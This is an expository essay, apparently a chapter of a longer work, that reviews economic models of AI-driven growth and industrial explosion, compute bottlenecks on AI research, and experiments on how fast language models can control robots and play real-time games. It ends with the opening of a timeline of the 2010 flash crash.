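| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
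|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| A third of all costs | +11% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Half of all costs | +19% | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of all costs | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones's own estimates fall in different places in this table. In January, he and Tonetti put thinking work at a third of the economy and estimated that making it infinitely productive would raise output by 50 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives his later estimate, in which thinking work is half of all inputs and replacing all of it raises output by 19 percent. That matches a σ of 0.2. With the σ from January, the same change would double output.

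Computers are the best evidence that σ is low. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to information technology peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 percent, because prices fell faster than use grew. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept growing. Studies of how easily machines replace labour in general typically estimate an elasticity of around 0.5. But none of this evidence comes from machines that can do whatever a person can.

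The software example is also narrow, because its 2 percent covers only what the economy now spends on software. A program that can run a warehouse also takes over the warehouse's tasks, which belong to a different part of the economy. Estimating the effect of AI therefore requires knowing how many tasks it will take over and when.

### The pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks. It listed tasks that had been essential to each industry for most of a century and classified them, year by year, as done by people or by machines. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. That means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the number of human tasks halves every 41 years.

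In Jones and Tonetti's account, automation matters because machines improve much faster than people do. When a machine first takes over a task, it costs about the same as the worker did, so little changes. The gain comes over the following decades as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have had no productivity growth since. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have limited the gains.

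In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the future, new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, output grows, and part of the extra output pays for research into more ideas. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but so gradually that output per person is only 4 percent above the old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. The title page carries the warning "Very preliminary — the numbers will change", and Jones and Tonetti single out ChatGPT's estimates as the weakest part. The result is also sensitive to small changes. If AI gives research productivity a one-time boost of 25 percent, the gain by 2040 is 22 percent instead of 4.

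In a March version, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.3, and the gain by 2060 fell to 13 percent. They also added a second simulation, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this means that growth keeps accelerating until something the equations leave out stops it. In the May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed a similar simulation, labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040.

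Critics, including the blogger Bayesian Investor, think even that is too slow. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He accepts that a low σ produces the slow growth in the main simulation, but points out that it does so only while people do the weak-link tasks. He expects robots that can do general physical work around 2030, and thinks energy and similar resources will be the scarce inputs after that. He reads the main simulation as having no such robots until the 2040s or later.

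Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that very little in the equations is specific to AI. In them, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. The equations also have no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose number grows with investment. Coey concedes that listing missing features is much easier than building a model that has them.

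The objection about aiming research at bottlenecks is weaker than it looks, because companies have always done this and the historical rate of 1.7 percent already includes the results. The objection about pace is strong. Jones and Tonetti's two March simulations use the same σ and differ only in how fast machines improve, yet one gives a gain of 13 percent by 2060 and the other an explosion. Their industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the progress the critics have in mind. The historical rate may still be a good guide to physical work, where progress has been slower, but nobody can establish that from the history alone.

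### Machines that build machines

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the human workforce grows by 1 percent a year regardless of how much the economy produces. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for a very different outcome, in which AI raises growth about tenfold. The central argument is that companies can manufacture AI workers. If an economy can turn its output into more workers as well as more machines, it can double everything it uses, then use the added output to double it again.

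Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen in three stages. In the first, called AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work. They wear phones or other sensors, and an AI watches them and tells them how to work better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that office workers who lose their jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these estimates give a factor of twelve, which they round down to about ten. A discussion forum summary of the same title says this could happen "within a few years".

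The estimate is probably too high, because the workers also need machines. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, provide four times the labour. But if labour accounts for two thirds of costs, σ is 1/2 and the stock of machines stays the same, output only doubles. With the threefold gain from better organisation, it rises sixfold. Even that counts part of the gain twice if the best firms are the best partly because they hire the best workers.

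Next come robot factories that need no human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast such factories could multiply in two ways:

- **From the value of existing factories.** American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value (the note prints billions by mistake). If all of that value went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Working through the night and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
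- **From the price of a robot.** A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people on $40,000 a year earns back its price in five months. Building new factories for the robots to work in would stretch this to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management would bring it back to about one.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The note isn't entirely consistent about the initial doubling time, which is about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

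Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar think that the number of robots will double between one and five times for each halving of their cost, and that each halving will double the growth rate. With three doublings per halving and a starting pace of one doubling a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and all the later ones together take another eighteen months. No real process could keep accelerating like this forever, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate a limit from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They expect the last stage, nanotechnology, to reach doubling times of days or weeks.

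That stage depends on the molecular machines whose feasibility Drexler and Smalley debated. The acceleration before it depends on every kind of equipment getting cheaper at a similar rate. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if robots get cheap quickly and transformers or furnaces don't, the equipment that stays expensive holds back the rest. That equipment would be a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, except that factories can make more of it.

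### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces these rough estimates with detailed government data. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts from the US input-output tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set. The tables record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points.

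Suppose an economy makes only one product, a general-purpose machine, and each dollar's worth of installed machines makes a dollar's worth of new ones a year. The economy uses up 35 cents of that output as supplies and needs 10 cents to replace machines that wear out. The other 55 cents can go into expansion, so the stock of machines grows at 55 percent a year and doubles in about 15 months. Binder does this calculation for all industries together, looking for the mix that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible, if nobody consumes anything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find that mix.

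Binder assumes that AI can do any work a person can do by thinking, including operating robots, and that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. A robot, a share of a data centre, or both take each human worker's place. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, so workers become a small part of the cost of production. The whole economy then doubles in roughly a year.

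His technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which uses 398 of the industries, gives growth rates under different assumptions. As doubling times, they are:

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours | 1.2 years |
| The same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | just over 2 years |
| Factories run as they would in a national emergency | 0.9 years |
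| Emergency running, with construction delays and costlier mining | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

In his shorter article, Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect growth, but by his own technical figures it would add most of a year to each doubling of the economy. His broader conclusion still holds, because a doubling time of two years is extremely fast for an economy that now takes decades to double.

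The delays are the part of this calculation most relevant to a fast mind. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. Materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing, and in an economy that doubles every ten months, a two-year wait is more than two doubling times. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average delay is about half the construction time because builders use some materials only near the end. With delays included, the economy still doubles in well under two years.

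It would start more slowly, because today's economy produces plenty of restaurant meals and houses but few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder works out the fastest route from the present mix of industries to the ideal one that doesn't lower living standards. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. With half of output going to investment and an average construction delay of six months, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

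Raw materials would slow this growth but not stop it. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even much poorer ores would add little to total costs. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold, and running everything on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. But factories in 2017 had features that robots don't need, and many were far less productive than the best in their industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* looks at how much faster the economy could grow by fixing these inefficiencies with existing technology.

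Binder assumes less flexibility than Jones and Tonetti do. In his tables, every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so σ is effectively zero for materials and machines. By the formula above, infinite productivity in some of the tasks would then add nothing. His economy still grows explosively because it can make more of every input, including workers. A low σ slows growth only when at least one essential input is hard to increase.

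Jones and Tonetti calculate income per person, which includes the value of nursing and teaching, while Binder counts physical output. He points out that factories can multiply just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Physical output could therefore double several times while measured income grew much less, because goods would become cheap and people would spend most of their money on whatever stayed scarce. Binder's measure is probably more useful for questions about danger, because a country can fight a war with more drones even if services like childcare remain scarce.

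His tables can still miss a bottleneck within an industry. In the comments under the technical post, a reader argued that factories for the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because they are so complex and take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital required, but that he hadn't looked into it in detail and might have missed a problem inside a larger category. The objection seems good, because a dollar figure for the electronics industry doesn't show that one step needs a lithography machine that few people know how to build.

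### When some tasks still need people

Binder argues that production could grow a lot even if machines could not do every task. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers who used to do the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. By then, he thinks, machines would probably be able to do the last tasks as well.

Freed workers matter, but the software example leaves them out because it holds everything except software constant. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation includes them. But 20-fold growth is only about 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year the economy would reach the limit in a little over four years. If half of output goes to consumption, a doubling takes 20 months by Binder's figures, and the limit is about seven years away. His answer therefore depends on engineers, or AI systems, solving the hardest automation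 problems within that time.

Workers are not interchangeable. Suppose 5 workers in every 100 do the task that machines can't, and only a tenth of the other 95 can learn it. Training them raises the number who can do the task from 5 to 14.5, so production can grow only about threefold. Extra workers don't help if the task is slow for some other reason, such as an inspector having to wait for concrete to harden.

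Jones and Tonetti consider the same case, in which people always do 5 percent of the tasks. In their model, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, their figure for how fast people get better at those tasks. Binder doesn't dispute that growth would slow, but he expects the economy to be enormous by then, and he counts only the tasks needed to make more machines. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia at night and rewiring an old building. Of the two, only the rewiring could delay a factory, and a new factory doesn't need an old building.

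### Research that waits for chips

These limits also apply to AI research, even though it happens inside computers. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and that takes chips, which are scarce. A laboratory whose AI systems think of a thousand promising changes a day may have the computing power to test only ten.

Whether this limits progress depends on σ, this time between research labour and computing power. If researchers can make up for fewer or smaller experiments by thinking more, σ is high, and more thinking keeps producing more progress. If every advance needs a fixed amount of computing, σ is close to zero, and faster thinking adds almost nothing once the chips are in full use.

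In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. Their main model suggests that the two are strong substitutes, so AI could keep improving itself without many more chips. A second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading companies' largest systems, puts σ at about zero. The same data are therefore consistent with either a runaway acceleration or hardly any, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. They had only limited data on wages and research computing, and they suggest randomised trials to settle the question.

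Results from small experiments often carry over to large models, which is why laboratories run them. But some behaviour may appear only at full scale, and to study it researchers have to train a full-scale model and wait. The need for large training runs could vary between parts of a research project. A faster way of multiplying matrices needs none, while a new training method may need several.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses a longer list of possible bottlenecks: human labour, chips for experiments, chips for running the AI researchers, chips for the final training run, and data. The last two could hold back AI even if ideas were plentiful. A company might discover a much better design and still lack the chips to train it at full size.

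*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress that people often confuse. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, a laboratory that gains only efficiency is soon limited by how fast its human staff can work, so capability eventually matters more. The calculation leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and a shortage of them could delay even a laboratory with no human staff.

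More chips would ease the shortage, but the physical economy produces them at the pace that Binder and Forethought were trying to estimate, so an AI that had run out of useful things to think about would have to wait for a new chip factory.

### The speed of adoption

AI changes little until people put it to use, and the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is a limit to how quickly that can happen. A new ability has to become a reliable product, and organisations then have to change their routines, training and rules to use it. People do those things at their own pace, however quickly the technology improves. The Carnegie Endowment classes both researchers among "the patient", who expect AI to change work gradually over several decades or longer.

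History supports their view. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, earlier technologies showed up in economic data years or decades after they arrived, once businesses had adapted. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they raced in the desert in 2005. Elsewhere, he points out that slow adoption doesn't necessarily delay the dangers as much as the benefits.

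Binder thinks slow adoption will delay the explosion by a few years at most. He compares AI workers to skilled immigrants, who can start work without anyone redesigning the workplace, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. The comparison with immigrants is fair for an AI that can do everything a person can. The fast uptake of chatbots is weaker evidence, because starting to use a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital.

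*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* answers Narayanan and Kapoor better with a simpler calculation. It assumes that existing companies hardly change, while a few investors build a separate group of fully automated factories that reinvest everything they make. If the investors put in 13 percent of national output each year, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it still doubles in about twelve. Slow adoption by almost everyone else would make surprisingly little difference, because the automated factories grow so fast by themselves.

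This avoids the slowness of old organisations, but laws still apply. New factories need land, permits, minerals and connections to the power grid, and a government can refuse all of them. Binder expects that some government would always agree, since a country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would have four times its rival's production. The input-output tables can't support this prediction, because it is about politics. In the slower of the two cases, governments would also have about a decade to see what was happening and decide whether to allow it.

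## Experiments on machines and people working against the clock

The large AI models that control robots today often take longer to choose a movement than the robot takes to make it, whereas Bostrom's fast mind has more than an hour to watch a teacup fall. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by Anthropic, reports that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay on its feet. The language models tested produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

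The same models write much faster than people do, but motor commands are long. A command for a humanoid robot with 29 joints is a list of 29 numbers. If each number takes four tokens, a model that produces 50 tokens a second needs more than two seconds to write the list. A model on specialised chips, at 1,000 tokens a second, would produce only about nine commands a second. When people stumble, by contrast, their reflexes begin to correct their balance before they have had time to think.

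### Why late commands go wrong

A robot's controller repeats a short cycle. It reads the cameras and joint sensors, works out the next movement and sends the command to the motors. If the calculation takes longer than one cycle, the command arrives after the scene has changed and may no longer suit it.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measure the delay in controller steps. If the model needs a time δ to produce its output and the robot needs a new command every Δt, the delay is

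d = δ/Δt, rounded down

A robot controlled at 50 commands a second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements directly. One of these, π0, has 3 billion parameters and takes 46 milliseconds to process its input on a powerful graphics card, so it is already two steps late before it starts computing the movement. A model with 7 billion parameters took at least 321 milliseconds, even after its developers had optimised it for speed. A dropped cup falls half a metre during that delay, which lasts 16 steps.

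Faster chips will shorten these delays, but Black and colleagues expect the best robot models to keep growing, which will lengthen the delays again. Running a model on a distant server allows a bigger computer but adds network delay.

### Planning a second ahead

Engineers reduce the problem by having the model plan several movements at once. In the tests by Black and colleagues, each plan covers 50 steps, or one second. In the simplest method, the robot carries out the first half of a plan, then stops and waits for a new one. The pauses waste time and make the robot move differently from the examples it learned from.

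The model could instead work out its next plan while the robot is still moving. But two good plans can conflict. Suppose the old plan takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. If the robot switches halfway, the arm jerks from one path to the other. Averaging the two plans may send the arm straight into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues propose, makes the new plan fit the old one. If the delay is six steps, the robot will have carried out the next six steps of the old plan before the new one is ready. The method therefore keeps those six steps unchanged and has the model fill in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The later steps of the old plan still influence the new one, but less the further ahead they are, so the model can respond to what the cameras have seen since the old plan was made.

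Black and colleagues first compared methods on 12 simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 attempts for each measurement. Real-time chunking worked best under delays, and its lead grew with longer delays. They then used a two-armed robot for six real tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable, and striking a match to light a candle. They ran ten trials of each task for each combination of method and delay, 480 in all.

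When the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the robot that paused between plans got steadily less done per minute, while the robot using real-time chunking got as much done as before. The averaging methods made the arms shake so badly that the robot's safety stop cut in. Even with the pauses left out of the timing, the robot finished sooner with real-time chunking, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. Real-time chunking's advantage in the final score was large on the candle task, the only one that didn't allow a second try.

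The tests on real hardware didn't include walking, where a delay can make a robot fall. The method also increases the time needed for each plan from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes a way to avoid this increase by training the model to handle delays, so that it has nothing extra to compute while the robot works.

Planning ahead lets a robot keep moving during a delay, but it can't respond to a surprise during the steps it has already fixed. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) likewise distinguishes keeping a robot supplied with actions from making it react well, and notes that the first doesn't guarantee success. In real-time chunking, the delay can't exceed half the length of the plan. A language model that takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to answer would therefore have to plan 5 to 10 seconds of movement, which might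 work for wiping a table but not for catching a ball.

### Slow planners with fast controllers

Another solution is to have the large model make fewer decisions. In some robots, a large model decides what to do at most a few times a second, and a small network turns each decision into rapid motor commands. People do something similar when they decide to cross a room and leave the individual steps to habit. Black and colleagues note that the small network has to stay small to be fast, which limits how skilled it can be.

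Berman and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the work between a language model and a faster controller. In the most demanding arrangement, the language model set the joints' movements itself. The researchers paused the simulation while the model was thinking, so the delay couldn't hurt its performance.

The models mostly failed even though the clock was stopped while they thought. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated robot dog balanced but couldn't get it to stand up. On kitchen tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a plate on a stove, the models succeeded between 0 and 5.5 percent of the time. Stopping the clock made the models in effect infinitely fast, so a faster version of the same model would have done no better. Longer reasoning made little difference to most of them. The main exceptions were GPT-5.4, which got better at controlling legs, and Claude Mythos Preview, which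 got better at navigating.

Better information helped more than extra thinking. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent when it could move a pointer over the camera image to get the identity and distance of whatever was there. These models couldn't reliably tell where things were, and thinking faster wouldn't have fixed that.

The models did better when they wrote a program to control the robot. A program can respond to each sensor reading within milliseconds, however long the model took to write it. Several models balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds this way, although only a few managed it on the first attempt. Even with a program, no model got the humanoid up from the floor.

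Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that had already learned to move the arm. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On 40 familiar tasks, every supervisor did worse than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview lost points by overriding it too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do, the strongest supervisors sometimes succeeded. A slow supervisor seems to be most useful when the fast controller hasn't learned the task.

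The few trials on a real robot dog went roughly as the simulations had suggested. No model could steer it through a full lap of the office corridors. In one run, Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, judged it to be safely off to one side, and steered the dog into it. The dog caught a leg in the bin and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

### Games that don't wait

Simple video games isolate the effect of time better than robot tests do, because a robot can also fail when its model misjudges distances. Wen, Ye and colleagues built three games for *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), all of which keep moving while a language model thinks. In the first, the model crosses a busy road. In the second, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, and in the third, it cooks with a partner who doesn't wait for it.

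Each game advances one step whenever the model generates a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the easiest pace to 4,000 at the hardest. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the snake keeps going straight and the cook stands still. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the hardware. Wen and colleagues used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to compare two ways of playing, scoring each from 0 to 1.

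A player with no time limit on its reasoning averaged a score of 0.92 at the slowest pace and 0.05 at the fastest. It often made sensible plans for a position that no longer existed. In one game it crashed into a wall because the snake had kept moving while the player reasoned. A player that always answered within the time limit kept its score as the pace rose, but fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. It would take the nearest food even when this would trap the snake a few moves later.

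Wen and colleagues then combined the two kinds of player. One model plans without interruption, and near the end of each step a quicker model reads the unfinished plan and the current position, then chooses a move. The pair scored 0.58 at the hardest pace and 0.50 in the hardest games, well above either player alone.

The pair also won when the researchers used a real clock. Over the internet, the models produced about 21 tokens a second, so the researchers set each step of the game to six minutes, at which rate a full game of 100 steps would last ten hours. The pair scored 0.88 at crossing the road, against 0.24 for the quick player and 0.12 for the slow one. The fastest chips, at 1,000 tokens a second, would shorten each step to eight seconds, but a person playing an ordinary game of Snake often has less than a second for each move.

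A year later, *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of the problem comes from training. Developers usually train language models on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where nothing changes until the model answers, so the models never learn to account for the time they spend thinking. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on the games Snake and Frogger (in which a frog has to cross a road). They allowed it between 50 and 400 tokens per step, far fewer than Wen and colleagues had allowed.

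They made three changes to the usual training. The game kept moving while the model reasoned, the model saw each new position as it appeared, and the pace started slow and gradually increased. The table shows the Snake scores as they added each change to the previous ones.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
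| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| The model also sees changes while reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The pace also increases gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The model's score at the hardest pace rose from 0.02 to 0.85 because it had learned how much thinking it had time for. Its size and the limit on how it generated tokens were the same in every row. At 50 tokens a second, the hardest pace would be one move a second, which is close to how people play. Even at that pace, the fully trained model, which still reasoned a little, did at least as well as one that had learned to move without reasoning.

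On a version of Snake that it hadn't trained on, the model scored only 0.60 at the hardest pace. Both games are also far simpler than a kitchen or a road with real traffic. Schneider and colleagues didn't train a leading model this way, so their results don't show how well one would do. But the results suggest that some of today's slowness is due to training, which could be improved, rather than to the speed of the chips.

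### A simulated humanoid

The models in the Anthropic tests are already out of date. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported on newer models controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test covered ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

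GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages around it. Loading a dishwasher was much harder, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts across all the models. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

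These results are much better than July's, when no model could get the same kind of humanoid up from the floor, but the tests aren't directly comparable because the tasks and controls were different. The new test is also a poor measure of reaction speed. A dish counts as loaded if it is resting in the rack with the robot's hands away from it, and the robot doesn't have to put it there quickly. The models can also write code, which lets them do much of their thinking before the robot moves.

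On real robots, language models are still slow and often fail. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a firm that evaluates robot software, gives results from the hardest tasks on a benchmark named RoboDojo-RC. The best language model fully completed one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in tokens. The 30 minutes includes time spent on the nine failures for every success, so a single attempt takes only about three minutes.

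Playground therefore expects the time per completed task to fall simply because the models will fail less often. On its index of robot skill, the leading system's odds of beating a 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. If the faster pace lasts another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace it would finish about a quarter. The faster pace has lasted only three months, which is a short time to base a forecast on, and it came mostly from two models released eight days apart.

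Results on single tasks can look much better. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 percent of trials on a real two-armed robot that had to select the right object, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. Toropov's company, Toloka, had to make adjustments for the model's delay, and each trial cost about $5. *Robot-Use Agents*, a page from MIT, attributes such delays to both the internet connection and the model's slow thinking. Running the model beside the robot would remove the connection delay but wouldn't make the model think faster.

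### A year of practice in an hour

A robot in a simulator can practise much faster than a real one. If a computer simulates 1,000 copies of a robot, each moving ten times faster than real time, the copies get a total of 10,000 hours of practice in one hour, which is more than a year. Most of this gain comes from running many copies, since each one practises for only ten hours. But the copies share what they learn, so for many skills this works almost as well as one robot practising for all 10,000 hours.

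A slow model can use this kind of practice to produce a fast controller for a robot. In the Anthropic tests, language models had four hours and a graphics chip to set up simulated training for a legged robot's controller. They had to decide what to reward the robot for, run the training and judge the outcome. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the best controllers. On simpler tasks, though, most models did better by writing a control program themselves, because setting up good training requires many decisions that have to fit together.

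Much of the skill a robot learns in simulation for walking and posture can carry over to a real machine. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller for humanoid robots that learned in simulation and then worked on real hardware with no further training. It turns instructions, such as a walking direction or the position of the hands, into rapid motor signals. It could therefore serve as the fast part of a robot's control system, with a language model as the slow part.

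Work with the fingers is harder to simulate, because a small error in friction or position can make the robot drop a part. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an article from the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells simulation tools, describes how researchers are now trying to teach robots in simulation to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Coding agents can also build the simulations and write the rewards, so people don't have to demonstrate each task by hand. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, warns that a robot trained this way adapts to the simulator's assumptions. Real motors have friction, slack between their gears and noisy sensors, and the simulator may model all of these incorrectly.

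Engineers often vary the simulated friction and weights at random during training, so that the real robot is like one more variation. This helps only if the real values fall within the range they chose. They could also simulate contact in more detail, but that slows the simulation and gives up some of the time saved.

Somebody still has to test the result on a real robot, which can't be sped up like a simulation. The 480 trials of real-time chunking took 28 hours of robot time. A simulator running 10,000 times faster than real time would simulate 28 hours of movement in about ten seconds. Using more robots would shorten most of the real tests, but not one that runs until gears wear out.

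### Fast advice for human hands

An AI without a robot can still give people instructions, as the Machine does in *Person of Interest*. Two groups of experiments have tested how much this speeds people up.

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. According to *Project Fetch* (2025), that team completed more tasks and took about half as long. It was also the only one to make real progress towards a dog that could find and bring back the ball by itself. With just two teams, though, some of the difference may have come from who was in them.

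Claude couldn't have done the job alone at the time. Ilie, Freeman and Troy report that Opus 4.1, the model the team used, got stuck working out how to connect to the robot dog. They repeated the exercise in 2026 with Opus 4.7 and did it largely without people. Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* describes three trials in which a researcher connected a laptop to the dog, typed the first instruction, and then mainly approved commands and the move from one task to the next. Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 programmed the dog about 20 times faster than the best human team had with Opus 4.1, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

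The robot dog walked no faster than before, so by Amdahl's law a twentyfold speed-up was possible only if waiting for the robot had taken up less than a twentieth of the people's time, or if Claude needed fewer test runs. Most of the work must therefore have been reading, programming and finding faults, which a language model can do quickly. Many jobs that look physical may contain a large share of this kind of work, particularly when beginners do them.

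Laboratory biology depends more on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices worked in a real laboratory with or without access to language models. Access didn't improve the main result, completion of a sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a difference. For part of the work, people with access needed less time and fewer attempts.

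Reducing the number of attempts can matter more than answering faster, because each attempt at growing cells takes as long as the cells need. Advice that prevents one failure can save days, whether it arrives in a second or an hour. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice, especially if they can watch through a camera and correct a mistake as it happens. But language models had already done well on written tests of biological knowledge, and that success didn't fully carry over to lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like.

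## Where the action is digital: markets, networks and mathematics

Machines can sell a share, break into a computer network or check a proof almost as fast as they can calculate, because these tasks involve sending and processing signals rather than moving objects or growing cells. Financial markets have the most exact records of machines acting at this speed, because exchanges log trades to the millisecond or finer.

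### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official timeline in *The Flash Crash*. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Gregg Berman, who worked on the inquiry at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the buyers disappeared.

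| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Waiting orders to buy are down to 15,000 contracts, from about 100,000 that morning |
| 2:45:28 | Only about 1,000 are left, and the exchange's computer pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then recovers |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Hundreds of individual shares and funds collapse, some to a penny or less |
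| 3:08 | Most prices are nearly back to where they started |

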